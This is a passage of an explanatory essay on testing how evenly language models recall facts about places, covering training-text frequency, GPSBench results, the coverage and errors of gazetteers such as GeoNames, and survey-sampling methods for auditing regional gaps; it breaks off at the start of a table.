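# Testing how evenly language models know the world's places, and what the results can support in an audit

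## What a test of place knowledge measures

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict which words come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, and people ask them where a town lies, which province it belongs to and how many people live there. Unless the model looks something up, its answers come from its training text, and people have written far more about some places than others. Janowicz, Mai and colleagues, a team made up largely of geographers, expect models' accuracy to vary by region for this reason (*Geography According to ChatGPT*, 2026). The usual way to check is a known-answer test, in which the tester takes the correct answers from a trusted record before questioning the model.

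Here, a model "knows" a town if it answers correctly when a tester asks about it. The narrower term is recall, which means producing a stored fact on request without looking it up.

### Why a model may know one region better than another

Many developers keep their training text private, so direct counts of place names are scarce. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) counts the country names in the published training text of OLMo-2, a family of open models. China appears 441 million times and Luxembourg 6.8 million, a ratio of about 65 to one. Across 215 countries and territories, a few names appear very often and most appear rarely. The drop is presumably steeper for towns.

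Chan and colleagues then asked models which of two countries is larger. Brazil covers 8.51 million square kilometres and France 552,000, but France appears about three times as often in the corpus. Early in training, models tend to pick the country mentioned more often in the text, so they get this pair wrong. The OLMo-2 models with 13 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) eventually learned to compare areas, but those with 1 and 7 billion never did. The team also trained much smaller models from scratch to test whether the frequency of mentions caused the errors. When the team evened out how often each country appeared in the training text, the models relied less on frequency and learned the correct comparison sooner. With the natural, uneven text, accuracy stayed higher to the end of training on pairs where the larger country was also the one mentioned more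 often. However, evening out the mentions means selecting different documents, which may change more than the counts, and the cost of training ruled out the same experiment on a large model.

Training text can also mention a place often without stating a particular fact about it. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that the number of times a fact appears in the training text strongly predicts whether the model recalls it, and that this relationship is visible from early in training. In *LMEnt* (2025), a set of tools for tracing knowledge back to training text, the best predictor of a right answer was the number of passages in which the subject and the answer occur together. So a town could appear often in sports coverage for decades while its population figure rarely appears with its name, and a model might do well on one question about the town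 and badly on another.

Researchers who cannot see the training text need a stand-in for prominence, meaning how much people have written about a place, whatever its size. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) used monthly Wikipedia page views, partly because counting names across billions of words takes a lot of computing and gives noisy results. Names are also ambiguous. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) did count city names, and had to leave out Pakistan's Hyderabad because India has one too. *Beyond Questions* (2026) used the number of statements about each subject in Wikidata, Wikipedia's companion database, and sorted subjects of all kinds into three bands of popularity. The share of recorded facts that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 produced rose from 0.242 in the lowest band to 0.285 and then 0.387. The share for Meta's Llama 4 Scout stayed between 0.059 and 0.081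 in all three bands. A model that recalls almost nothing can therefore show only small gaps between regions.

How often a country appears in training data depends partly on its wealth, but also on its population. Kerche, Zook and Graham (2026), in *The silicon gaze*, use the term "availability bias" for the advantage of material that is easy to collect from the web, which is mostly in English, from the Global North, and produced by institutions. They trace this bias back to the age of print, when a few European and North American cities made most of the world's maps and reference books. *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models* (2024) found a correlation of 0.52 between a country's population and the number of times its name occurs in an extract of the Pile, another training corpus. *The Culture Funnel* (2026) found that India features most in the cultural content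 of training data, with the usual long tail of places that appear rarely. A researcher who assumes in advance which regions a model will know poorly may therefore group the places badly.

### One question, from gazetteer row to regional average

A test of place recall needs a list of places and facts about them, which usually comes from a gazetteer, a dictionary of place names. In the most widely cited definition, which *Digital gazetteers* (Wijegunarathna, Stock and Jones, 2025) takes from earlier work, each entry has a name, a location and a type, such as river or town. Many gazetteers also give the larger unit that contains the place. GeoNames, a free online gazetteer that merges more than a hundred sources, is often used to test language models, but its publishers offer the data "as is" and do not promise that it is complete.

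Ideal Postcodes, a British address-lookup company, gives a sample row of place data in its documentation: Strumpshaw, latitude 52.60599, longitude 1.47572, type code ADM4 (a fourth-level administrative unit), in Norfolk, in England, population 0. The zero means the population figure is missing, since people do live in Strumpshaw.

*GPSBench* (Truong, Lau and Qi, 2026) turned rows like this into 57,800 questions about coordinates and places. It drew on towns and cities with more than 15,000 recorded inhabitants, which excluded Strumpshaw, with its recorded population of zero. It included Canidelo, a small place in the municipality of Vila Nova de Gaia in northern Portugal. Canidelo's row gives a name, coordinates, a country and any alternative spellings. The question-writing program puts the coordinates, roughly 41.12 north and 8.65 west, into a fixed template that asks what city is located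 there. It first shifts many of its test points by a random distance, typically a kilometre or less, so that a model cannot succeed by matching a memorised string of digits. The model must finish with a single line giving its final answer.

In a closed-book test, the model answers without a map, search engine or supplied documents. Grounding is the opposite, where the model is given search results or verified records to answer from. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a general test of factual knowledge, separates the two because when a model is given the answer, its score reflects how well it uses that material and no longer isolates what it has stored.

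Suppose the reply is Porto. That would be a sensible guess, because Porto is the big city just across the river, and Truong and colleagues found that wrong replies often name a prominent city in the right country or region. Prominence misleads models in other tasks too. Given the name Rye, they assumed the English town when the question concerned one in Australia. The grader accepts only Canidelo, in any spelling that GeoNames lists, so Porto scores zero. The team concedes that this is harsh. GeoNames records a city as a single point, and a model that names the town next door may know the geography well and still receive no credit.

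Whether a reply is correct depends on the scale, meaning the size of the unit asked about. The same reply would be correct if marked by country, since Porto is in Portugal. In GPSBench, 80.4% of the replies that got the city wrong had the country right.

At the city scale, though, a region's accuracy is the average of the ones and zeros scored by the places tested there, so Canidelo's zero is averaged with the scores of other places in its part of Europe. Each place counts once, regardless of population. In a region with fifty tested towns, a single reply would change the average by two percentage points. Fourteen models available in January 2026 averaged 14.7% accuracy on this task for North America, 11.0% for Western Europe, 3.8% for East Asia and 2.6% for South Asia.

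A regional gap is the difference between two such averages. Some studies compare error instead of accuracy, or group places by income instead of by continent. Accuracy on questions about North America is 12.1 percentage points higher than on questions about South Asia, or nearly six times as high, so the same result can sound modest or alarming depending on how it is reported. The models still failed on more than 85% of the North American questions, so it would be misleading to say they know North America well.

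Some GPSBench tasks need only arithmetic, so they serve as a control for place knowledge. When asked to compute the distance between two pairs of coordinates, models scored between 74.6% and 83.3% in every part of the world. The large regional gaps appear when models must match a name to a location. Truong and colleagues attribute these gaps to uneven training text. That fits the counts in OLMo-2, but it remains an inference, and at least one other explanation is possible. In a densely settled region, several towns may lie within a few kilometres of any given point, which makes the exact name harder to identify even if the model's training text covered all of them well. The team's difficulty ratings allow for this with small cities. It could explain some of South Asia's low score, but the regional average does not show how much.

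A wrong reply also doesn't mean that the model has nothing stored about Canidelo. The question tests only the link from coordinates to name, and few people ask about towns that way. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a broader factual test, uses more ordinary questions, each asking for one fact that will not change and that Wikipedia supports. A tester following those rules might ask which municipality Canidelo belongs to, and a model that placed the town wrongly on the map might answer correctly. The Wikipedia rule is meant to make it likely that the fact was in the model's training data, so that a miss counts as a failure of recall, but it also excludes any fact that Wikipedia lacks.

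GPSBench also gave models a city's name and latitude and asked for the longitude. Replies fell within a tenth of a degree only 8.3% of the time on average, and 12.4% for the best model. Models that had memorised GeoNames would have done far better. A known-answer test therefore seems to sample knowledge absorbed from ordinary writing and check it against a list the model has not memorised.

### Recall, opinion and internal representation

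Discussions of geographic bias often include findings about models' opinions of places, which do not measure recall. In *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased*, Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (2024) asked models to rate locations on subjective traits such as the attractiveness, morality and intelligence of residents, and the models gave lower ratings to poorer areas. This result is troubling, but it cannot show which facts a model has or lacks, because no trusted record holds a correct answer to such questions. A model could name every district capital correctly and still give insulting ratings to the people who live there.

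The other kind of finding comes from inside the model. Researchers train a small separate program, called a probe, to predict a town's coordinates from the numbers the model computes while processing the town's name. Barenholtz (2026) showed in *World Properties without World Models* that simple word vectors, which record only which words tend to occur near one another, support much of the same prediction. They accounted for 50 to 59% of the variation in coordinates, compared with the 88 to 91% that earlier researchers had reported for a full language model. The full model has a real advantage, but even a perfect probe would show only that location can be read out of the model's internal numbers. A known-answer test directly checks whether the model gives the right answer when a person asks.

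### What the evidence has to settle

Research on place knowledge examines whether recall is uneven across regions and scales, and whether a measured gap shows what information a deployed system has about regions and the people who live in them.

GPSBench alone gives some evidence that language models know the world's places unevenly, for one type of fact and one gazetteer. The size of the gap and which regions lag could depend on the places and facts a tester chooses, so it helps to have studies with different designs.

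The question about deployed systems is harder, because a deployed system includes search tools, built-in instructions and the user's own settings, and may behave quite differently from the bare model in a closed-book test. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) measured the difference using questions written for models that search the web. With every tool switched off and four attempts allowed, models still answered 38.9% of the questions on average, so even a test of searching measures a good deal of stored knowledge. The bigger problem for an auditor is that closed-book scores did not predict how much a model gained from searching. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 20.4% from memory and gained 49.4 points when it could search, while MiniMax M2.5, the strongest from memory on one of the benchmarks, gained 28.5 points there. For places, search might close a regional gap, or widen it if the web has little information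 about the towns that the training text rarely covered.

Janowicz and colleagues think the biggest recent change in deployed systems may be their ability to decide when to use outside tools. They warn that this can hide weaknesses in the underlying model that resurface later in another task. Truong and colleagues make a related case for continuing to test without tools, because some products must run offline, answer quickly or keep data private, and because tool use can mask the biases of training text. On that view, a gap found by testing without tools matters even when a search engine would have filled it.

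The test is an even less direct measure of what a model knows about the people who live in these places. Canidelo's grade depends on the town's name and its location on the map, and a model could get both right while knowing nothing accurate about the residents, their work or their local services. Drawing conclusions about inhabitants from these grades also requires assuming that the tested places represent where people in the region live, and that the tested facts are related to the ones those people would need a system to get right.

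## How complete the place lists and encyclopedias are

Whether a set of tested towns represents a region depends first on the list the tester drew them from. The test can't include a town that is missing from the list, and if the list gives the wrong coordinates for a town, the tester can mark a model's correct answer wrong.

Nobody has a complete list of the world's places against which to check the others. Geographers proposed a world gazetteer at an international congress in 1891, and the United Nations took up the idea in the 1950s, but Wijegunarathna and colleagues report that the plan failed because of differences between countries. So researchers have had to judge the existing lists by comparing them with population figures, with each other, or with the records of a country that keeps good ones.

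### Where the entries are

GeoNames has been studied most closely. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Mapping the GeoNames Gazetteer* (2013) mapped the number of place names in each square a tenth of a degree wide, and the pattern did not match that of population. The United States had a quarter of the names. Names were dense in Western Europe, but also in Nepal, Iran and Sri Lanka. Nepal ranked eleventh in the world, with more names than India and the United Kingdom combined. Iran had about as many as Germany, and North Korea had almost as much detail as Austria.

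In *Mapping information wealth and poverty*, Graham and De Sabbata (2015) found that a country's density of place names in GeoNames is correlated with its policies on internet access and open data, as well as its wealth and population. Open data policy probably matters because GeoNames can import a national file only if the government releases it.

The number of GeoNames entries per country is still out of proportion to population. *Overall summary*, a recent tally of the downloadable GeoNames file, lists 25,481 entries for North Macedonia and 38,291 for Portugal, although Portugal has more than five times as many people.

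These counts include streams, hills and wells, which a test of town knowledge doesn't use. When the Oxford Internet Institute counted only cities and towns, Europe's share rose and many entries in Africa and Asia dropped out, because most entries there had a recorded population of zero, like Strumpshaw's. A test with a population threshold, such as the 15,000 that GPSBench uses, drops every place without a population figure. Larger towns presumably have a figure more often than villages do, so few places above 15,000 may be lost, but the losses are probably uneven across continents.

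### Who made the lists

GeoNames does no surveying of its own, so its coverage reflects the needs of the bodies whose files it merges and what volunteers add. Its list of main sources begins with US government bodies, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Board on Geographic Names for foreign places and the Geological Survey for places in the United States. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency supports military and intelligence work, and its names server holds more than 8 million features in foreign countries, with spellings approved by the Board. The agency describes the server's coordinates as "approximate and intended for finding purposes".

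The Oxford Internet Institute thought the agency's mission might explain the detail in Iran, North Korea and Sri Lanka. None of the three had a government institution among GeoNames' main sources, while Germany and Austria had many. Nepal's total apparently comes from a project the European Union funded in 2001, and Haiti's from volunteers who mapped the country after the 2010 earthquake. These explanations are plausible but hard to confirm, because GeoNames does not record the source of each entry.

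Coverage at national borders gives better evidence of the role of national files. Acheson, De Sabbata and Purves (2017), in *A quantitative analysis of global gazetteers*, compared GeoNames with the Getty Thesaurus of Geographic Names, which museums use to catalogue their collections. They mapped the density of populated places, streams, mountains and hills in each, and ran correlations and regressions on the counts. The two lists differed widely, coverage changed sharply at national borders, and a few countries dominated the totals for natural features. A jump in the number of villages at a border could reflect a real difference in settlement, but streams and hills continue across borders, so a jump in those is more likely to come from the files.

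The current statistics pages show the same thing. Finland has 40,262 of the 54,163 swamps in GeoNames, about three quarters of the total, which is more than its real share even though the country is boggy. Mexico has a fifth of the listed intermittent streams and Australia a fifth of the listed wells. Administrative units matter more to a tester, since many questions are about which unit contains a given town. GeoNames lists 19,194 of them in Madagascar, 15,256 in China and 3,354 in Russia. A tester who drew units at random would ask about Madagascar more often than about China, and nearly six times as often as about Russia.

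Official name data is still hard to get for some countries. United Nations naming experts keep a working list of who publishes it, hosted by BKG, Germany's federal mapping agency. According to a February 2026 note, Albania's names are free for public use on a state website. The rows for Afghanistan and Algeria are blank, which may only mean that nobody has checked yet.

### Names, entries and places

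A gazetteer's size is a poor guide to how many places it covers. GeoNames advertises over 25 million names, but those names belong to about 12 million features, of which it counts 4.8 million as populated places. Most of the extra names are translations and alternative spellings. Its statistics page gives 5.1 million populated places, and *Overall summary* gives 5.18 million among 13.4 million entries of all kinds. Many places also share a name, so the 13.4 million entries have only 8.2 million different main names.

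A single place can also have several entries. In *Locating Past Places in Britain*, Aucott and Southall compared the January 2019 GeoNames file for the United Kingdom with the US agency's file from which it partly derives. GeoNames had 63,106 entries and the agency 32,444, but the two had almost the same number of populated places, 18,334 and 17,285. Much of the difference in entries was parishes, the smallest units of local government in England. A parish usually takes its name from its main village, so the same name appears twice at nearly the same spot. Most of the rest was buildings and other point features, including 8,275 hotels. Aucott and Southall's own historical database groups 71,468 British administrative units into 22,311 places.

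The populated places in the GeoNames statistics include 50,656 abandoned settlements, 3,089 settlements destroyed by war or natural disaster, and 152,319 sections of larger towns. These entries are not errors, since GeoNames gives each kind its own code, but a tester who uses every "populated place" will ask about abandoned settlements and suburbs along with inhabited towns.

### How much the lists miss

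Britain is a good place to measure what gazetteers leave out, because its mapping agency, the Ordnance Survey, publishes its own detailed lists of places. De Sabbata and Acheson (2016) compared GeoNames and the Getty thesaurus with these lists. The two gazetteers gave inconsistent pictures of the country, and both were far less detailed than the Ordnance Survey lists.

Aucott and Southall's figures show where coverage becomes incomplete. The Ordnance Survey's Open Names file has 42,930 settlements in Great Britain. The agency links each one, where possible, to its entries in GeoNames and in DBpedia, a database that volunteers extract from Wikipedia.

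| Type of settlement | In the official file | Linked to GeoNames | Linked to DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 64 | 58 (91%) | 28 (44%) |
| Town | 1,358 | 1,313 (97%) | 1,273 (94%) |
| Village | 15,133 | 8,130 (54%) | 8,534 (56%) |
| Hamlet | 12,826 | 1,775 (14%) | 2,480 (19%) |
| Suburban area | 10,824 | 1,362 (13%) | 2,361 (22%) |
| Other settlement | 2,725 | 610 (22%) | 668 (25%) |
| All | 42,930 | 13,248 (31%) | 15,344 (36%) |

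Only 28 of the 64 British cities have a link to DBpedia, but all of them have Wikipedia articles. The matching clearly fails at times, so a place without a link may still be in the encyclopedia. The real coverage must be somewhat higher than the table shows.

It can't be much higher, though. GeoNames had 18,334 populated places for the whole UK, and even if each matched a different settlement in the official file, they would cover only 43% of it. Aucott and Southall also counted the entries in three old districts of north Norfolk, without relying on links, and found 67 populated places in GeoNames and 126 settlements in the official file.

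In one of the best-mapped countries in the world, the most popular gazetteer has nearly all the towns, perhaps half the villages and a small share of the hamlets and suburbs. A test of whether models know small places less well than large ones therefore relies on the least complete part of the list. The hamlets that are listed may also be better documented than those left out, which would make a model's knowledge of small places look better than it is.

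For most countries no such comparison exists. Ahlers (2013), in *Assessment of the Accuracy of GeoNames Gazetteer Data*, found that GeoNames had no entries in some areas of Tegucigalpa, the capital of Honduras, where there are neighbourhoods. He could see the gaps on a map but had no official list he could use to count them.

### Errors in the entries that are there

While building a local search engine, Ahlers noticed that GeoNames placed many towns in Honduras on a regular grid. The cause becomes visible when the decimal coordinates are converted to degrees, minutes and seconds. GeoNames lists the Tegucigalpa neighbourhood of Florencia, for instance, at 14.08333 north and 87.18333 west, which is 14°05′00″ and 87°11′00″. Both seconds values should be exactly zero by chance for well under one place in a thousand, but they were zero for 9,391 of the 12,237 populated places in Honduras, or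 77%. Someone had evidently kept only whole minutes before the data reached GeoNames, and a minute there is about 1.8 kilometres.

This imprecision makes some test questions ambiguous. Because many places sit on the same grid points, 4,823 places (39%) have exactly the same coordinates as at least one place with a different name. A question that gives those coordinates and asks for the name has more than one right answer, but the answer key may accept only one. Larger towns are probably less affected. Ahlers noted that Tegucigalpa had full coordinates.

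He found other faults too:

- GeoNames listed Florencia as an ordinary town. Only 3 entries in all of Honduras had the code for part of a town, against 2,561 in Germany.
- Another 232 places were near-duplicates, with the same name and type as a neighbour less than two kilometres away. Two entries for El Remolino were 240 metres apart, and the satellite image showed one very small settlement.
- Some entries for Honduras lay inside El Salvador. Part of this was a leftover from a border dispute that followed a war in 1969.
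- Several islands off the north coast appeared about five and a half kilometres from their true position.

Such errors do not consistently track poverty. The share of places with coordinates cut to whole minutes was 86% in Guatemala and 87% in Panama, but 19% in Nicaragua and 22% in Costa Rica, about the same as Germany's 21%. Ahlers (2015), in *Surveying GeoNames Gazetteer Data for the Nordic Countries*, later found 76% in Sweden and 74% in both Finland and Iceland, against 6% in Denmark. An entry's quality seems to depend on which file it came from. GeoNames may have corrected some of these coordinates since, but its current pages do not show how many.

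Population figures were scarce in rich countries as well. Only 6% of populated places in Denmark and Finland had a population figure, and 12% in Sweden. In the Central American countries of the 2013 study, the share was between 3 and 7%. Missing figures therefore don't show that a country is poor, although the Oxford map shows that the gaps had the largest effect in Africa and Asia.

Other fields have gaps that limit what a tester can ask. In the tally of the current file, 72% of entries have a code for the second level of administration, such as a county, 30% have one for the third level and 6% for the fourth. Some of the missing codes are expected, because some countries have no fourth level. But a tester who wants to ask which municipality contains a village can find the answer in the file only for some countries. At least 40% of entries have no alternative names, so the answer key has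 only one accepted spelling for those places.

Checking one gazetteer against another is of limited help. The Getty thesaurus had 218 entries for Honduras when GeoNames had more than 18,600, and in most of the Nordic countries it had at most about a tenth as many places as GeoNames had populated places. Larger gazetteers often copy data from other lists. *State of the Gazetteer in 2023* (nvkelso, 2023) breaks down the sources of Who's On First, an open gazetteer with about 5 million administrative places. About 4.19 million of them, or 84%, take their location from GeoNames. Ahlers pointed out that two lists will agree on a mistake they both copied.

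### Why an encyclopedia is a worse source of test places

Because the gazetteers have so many faults, a tester might instead draw places from Wikipedia or a database built on it. Wikipedia has richer facts than a gazetteer, and more people read its articles and might spot an error. But its coverage is also uneven, in a way that is harder to correct for.

Graham, Hogan and colleagues (2014) found in *Uneven Geographies of User-Generated Information* that Wikipedia had little content about places in much of the world. A few conditions explained much of the variation between countries, but some parts of the world had far less content than those conditions predicted. The team concluded that better internet connections are necessary for people to write about a place, but not sufficient.

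Databases of facts have been more uneven. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Geographic Knowledge in Freebase* (2014) counted the places in Freebase, a database that Google used for the information panels in its search results and has since closed. Of its 43 million entries, 478,000 had coordinates. The United States had over 45% of these and Europe a third. Freebase listed more places in Massachusetts than in China. It had one place for every 1,500 people in the United States, one for every 300,000 in China and one for every 470,000 in Indonesia, the lowest rate in the world. Outside Europe and North America, only Australia, China, India and Japan had more entries than Antarctica.

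GeoNames also had a large American share, at a quarter, but it covered Iran, Nepal and North Korea well. Military and aid agencies list villages that no volunteer has ever written about. This makes the gazetteer useful for a coverage audit, because it includes places with little written about them.

In the British figures, DBpedia matched 36% of the official settlements and GeoNames matched 31%. DBpedia also did better on hamlets and suburbs. A list's size alone therefore doesn't show how complete it is, and in a country with many volunteer editors, an encyclopedia may be the more complete list.

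The stronger objection is that language models learn from Wikipedia itself. Training text usually includes it, and the Pile, the corpus mentioned earlier, contains the English edition. An article on a small town puts its name in the same passage as its province, river and population, and the number of such passages was the best predictor of a right answer in *LMEnt*. A tester who draws towns from Wikipedia therefore picks the towns that a model has had the best chance to learn. The test leaves out the others, where the model would probably do worst, and there are more of them in the regions that Wikipedia covers thinly. As a result, the measured gap between regions will tend to be too small.

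Freebase had one place for every thousand people in Slovenia, so it must have included small villages there. In Indonesia it probably had little beyond the larger towns and the best-known sights. A test that drew equally from the two countries would compare Slovenian villages with Indonesian cities, and a model might well score higher on Indonesia than on Slovenia.

The same overlap weakens the answer key. If an article gives a wrong or outdated population figure, the grader will mark a model that learned it from that article as correct, and a model that gives the true figure as wrong. An answer key taken from an independent record would at least not favour a model that had copied the article's error.

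Wikipedia can still be a useful source of questions. The Wikipedia rule in *The FACTS Leaderboard* suits a test of memory, but in a coverage audit it would exclude many of the places the audit is meant to find.

Gazetteers are not wholly separate from training text either, since GeoNames is free to download and many websites copy it. The longitude results from GPSBench suggest that models have not memorised it, at least for towns above 15,000 people. GeoNames also links some of its places to their Wikipedia articles. Ahlers's survey found links to articles in any language for 6% of populated places in Finland, 8% in Denmark and Sweden, 18% in Norway and 25% in Iceland. Some places without a link surely have an article, as with the British cities. A tester can still use the links to measure the problem with little effort, by drawing places from the gazetteer, splitting them by whether they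 have a link, and comparing a model's scores on the two groups within each region.

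## How places are sampled and answers graded

A sampling frame is the list from which researchers draw a sample. The University of Michigan's *Coverage error*, an entry in a survey-research glossary, describes four ways in which a frame can fail to match the population. The frame may omit some members, include entries that don't belong, list one member several times, or combine several members in one entry. Gazetteers have all four faults. GeoNames has gaps, abandoned settlements and duplicates, and an entry for a municipality may cover a dozen villages.

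### Places missing from the list

A patient tester can delete duplicates and abandoned settlements before drawing the sample. Missing places are a harder problem, because the tester can't see how the model would have done on them. Their effect on a region's score depends on c, the share of the region's places that are on the list, and on how well the model knows the places on and off it:

true accuracy = (c × accuracy on listed places) + ((1 − c) × accuracy on unlisted places)

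In an invented example, the test list includes 95% of the places in region X but only 40% of those in region Y. In region X, the model is right about 70% of the listed places and 30% of the unlisted ones. In region Y, it is right about 65% and 20%. The tester sees only the listed places, so the reported scores are 70% and 65%, a gap of 5 points. Across all places, accuracy is 0.95 × 70% + 0.05 × 30% = 68% in region X and 0.40 × 65% + 0.60 × 20% = 38% in region Y, so the true gap is 30 points.

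In each region, the error equals the share of places missing from the list multiplied by the difference in accuracy between listed and unlisted places, which gives 2 points in region X and 27 in region Y. A list could omit many places without causing error if the model knew them as well as the listed ones. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Coverage Rates Definitions* gives the same condition for household surveys, which may be inaccurate if the people or homes they miss differ from those they reach. Language models very likely know unlisted places less well, because a village that no compiler has listed is probably one that few people have written about.

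A larger sample doesn't correct for entries missing from the list it is drawn from. The course notes *Chapter 5 Total Survey Error framework* give a small example in which the best-paid employee is absent from a staff list. Eight names drawn from the shortened list have mean earnings of 1,431, against 1,515 for the full list. Part of that shortfall could be chance, since any eight people will differ a little from the whole staff. Averaging hundreds of such samples would remove the chance part but not the effect of the missing employee.

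A tester can estimate c if someone else has counted the region's settlements. The Census Bureau calculates a coverage rate for its survey by dividing the survey's estimate of a population by an independent estimate and multiplying by 100. The same calculation gives GeoNames a coverage rate of at most 43% for Britain, so region Y is not an extreme case. Duplicates can inflate the rate. If a region has 1,000 villages and the list has 900 entries, the rate is 90%, but if 200 of the entries are duplicates, the list has only 700 of the villages.

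Accuracy on the unlisted places is harder to estimate, but a tester can work out limits on each region's true accuracy. If the model knew none of the unlisted places in region Y, its true accuracy there would be 26%. If it knew them as well as the listed ones, its accuracy would be 65%. For region X, the limits are 66.5% and 70%. So, if models know unlisted places no better than listed ones, a measured gap of 5 points is compatible with a true gap of 1.5 to 44 points.

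Only better information about unlisted places can narrow that range. A tester could pick a few districts at random, use local records or detailed maps to find every settlement in them, and question the model about the settlements the gazetteer lacks. Aucott and Southall did the first half of this for three districts in north Norfolk. The work is slow, but even a hundred unlisted places per region would allow an estimate instead of a guess.

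Testers can also lose places from a sample after drawing it, by removing easy questions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, describes a test of 6,000 factual questions on fields such as law, health and software. The team tried each question on models from many developers to make sure the final set was hard enough. In October 2026 the firm released *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which left out questions that had become so easy that they no longer separated the models.

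Removing questions that every model gets right makes sense for ranking models, but it would distort a comparison of regions. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly in one region and 30 of 100 in another, a gap of 40 points. If every model gets 60 of the first region's questions and 20 of the second's right, removing those questions leaves 10 correct answers in each region. The scores become 10 out of 40, or 25%, and 10 out of 80, or 12.5%. The gap shrinks to 12.5 points, although the model's knowledge hasn't changed.

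### Counting places or counting people

A model's average score over places can differ widely from its average over the people who live in them. In a region with one city of 1,000,000 people and 99 villages of 1,000 people each, a model that knows only the city scores 1% if each place counts once, but 91% (1,000,000 out of 1,099,000) if each place counts in proportion to its population. A model that knows every village but not the city scores 99% by place and 9% by population.

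Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The first is the chance that the model knows a place picked at random from the map, and the second is the chance that it knows the home town of a resident picked at random. The first matters more when auditing a tool for census workers or ambulance dispatchers, who must deal with every village. The second may be better for estimating how often ordinary users get a wrong answer, although people also ask about places where they don't live.

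Gazetteers often lack the population figures needed to weight places by population. Treating a missing figure as zero gives the place no weight, which has the same effect as removing it from the list.

A third option weights places mostly by population but still counts small ones. Schwöbel, Golebiowski and colleagues (2023), in *Geographical Erasure in Language Generation*, studied how often models complete phrases such as "I live in" with each country's name. They compared the model's probability for a country with that country's share of the world's English speakers, and counted the country as erased if its share was more than three times the probability. Each erased country adds to the total score its share multiplied by the logarithm of the ratio of share to probability. The study did not test recall, but its scoring could be used in a test that does.

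If a country has 20% of the speakers and the model gives it a probability of 5%, the ratio is 4, and the country adds 0.20 × ln 4, or about 0.28, to the total. A country with 1% of the speakers and a probability of 0.25% has the same ratio and adds about 0.014. Both countries count as erased by the same ratio test, but the small one adds a twentieth as much. Schwöbel and colleagues wanted both properties, because underpredicting a large country affects more users.

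The data covered the 127 countries in a Wikipedia list of English-speaking populations. A country missing from that list could not count as erased, however rarely the model mentioned it.

### Which places to draw, and how many

A random draw works badly when a few places matter much more than the rest. If a tester draws ten places at random from the region with one city and 99 villages, the city is absent nine times out of ten, and the model scores zero both by place and by population. In the other draws, it scores 10% by place and 99% by population. None of these results matches the true figures of 1% and 91%.

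The usual remedy is stratified sampling, in which the tester sorts places into groups, or strata, and samples each one separately. The strata can be size bands, types of settlement, provinces, or places with and without a Wikipedia article. Here the tester would put the city in its own stratum, so that every sample includes it.

The tester then has to weight each stratum's result by its share of the region's places. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a region's list has 200 towns, 1,800 villages and 8,000 hamlets, and a model is right about 80% of the towns, 40% of the villages and 10% of the hamlets. A random sample of 400 places would include about eight towns, too few to measure accuracy on towns well, so the tester draws 130 places from each stratum. The plain average of the three results is 43%. But towns are only 2% of the places, villages 18% and hamlets 80%, so the accuracy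 for the region is 0.02 × 80 + 0.18 × 40 + 0.80 × 10, or about 17%. Without the weighting, the tester would overstate the score by 26 points.

Stratifying also shows whether a regional gap comes from a difference in settlement size. Suppose a second region has 1,000 towns, 4,000 villages and 5,000 hamlets, and the model scores the same on each type as in the first region. Its overall score there is 29%, 12 points higher than in the first region. The gap means the model is more likely to answer correctly about a random place in the second region, but it is not evidence that the model does worse on the first region's villages than on the second's. The mix of settlement types may also depend on how the list was compiled, since some compilers included hamlets and others did not.

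How many questions each region needs depends on the size of the gap the tester wants to detect. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 50% in one region and 60% in another. By convention, the tester accepts a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. That 80% is the test's power. Each answer scores one or zero, so its variance is p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy. This gives 0.25 for the first region and 0.24 for the second. The number of questions needed in each region is

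n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.25 + 0.24) ÷ (0.60 − 0.50)² ≈ 385

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance. Even with 385 questions per region, the estimate is rough. An observed gap of 10 points has a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 17 points.

Smaller gaps need many more questions, because the formula divides by the square of the gap. To detect 50% against 55%, the tester needs about 1,560 per region. GPSBench reports average scores across fourteen models of 14.7% in North America and 2.6% in South Asia. For a model with those scores, about 80 questions per region would be enough to detect the difference. To tell East Asia's 3.8% from South Asia's 2.6%, the tester would need about 3,400. The ranking of the low-scoring regions is therefore much less certain than the gap between the top and the bottom.

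The formula assumes that the answers are independent, meaning that getting one question right doesn't change the chance of getting the next one right. Questions about the same town break this assumption, since a model that knows the town's province is more likely to know its river too. The design effect is the factor by which the number of questions must grow to keep the same precision. It equals 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions in each cluster (here, a town) and ρ (rho) measures how alike the answers within a cluster are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With five questions per town and ρ = 0.25, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.25 = 2, so the tester needs 770 questions per region instead of 385, spread over 154 towns. One question about each of 385 towns would be as precise.

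Clusters can be larger than a town. Villages in the same district may all get their coverage from one local newspaper or one keen Wikipedia editor. If a tester takes 50 villages from each of a few districts to save effort, a ρ of only 0.1 gives a design effect of 5.9, which raises the number of questions needed from 385 to nearly 2,300.

Repeating questions about the same places can produce a large total of answers that adds less information than it seems to. Schwöbel and colleagues asked for a home country in 955 ways, built from 16 basic phrasings by changing the subject ("You live in", "He lives in"). That is a good check on whether the wording matters, but it gives no information about countries beyond the 127 tested. Jackson and colleagues gave some models their whole test ten times, and the overall score hardly changed (the standard deviation was below 0.005). This shows that the models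 answer the same questions consistently, but not how much the score would change with different questions, which a tester who has sampled towns needs to know. Asking fourteen models about the same towns has the same limitation, because if the towns happen to be unusually obscure, all fourteen scores will be low.

Tests of whole countries are limited to about 200 places, so the tester can add questions only by asking about more facts for each country. This raises m, the number of questions per country, and therefore the design effect.

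### Where the borders go

The tester also has to decide how to group the places. The table gives invented accuracy scores, in per cent, for six provinces of one country, each with the same number of tested places.

| | West | Centre | East | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coast | 80 | 70 | 60 | 70 |
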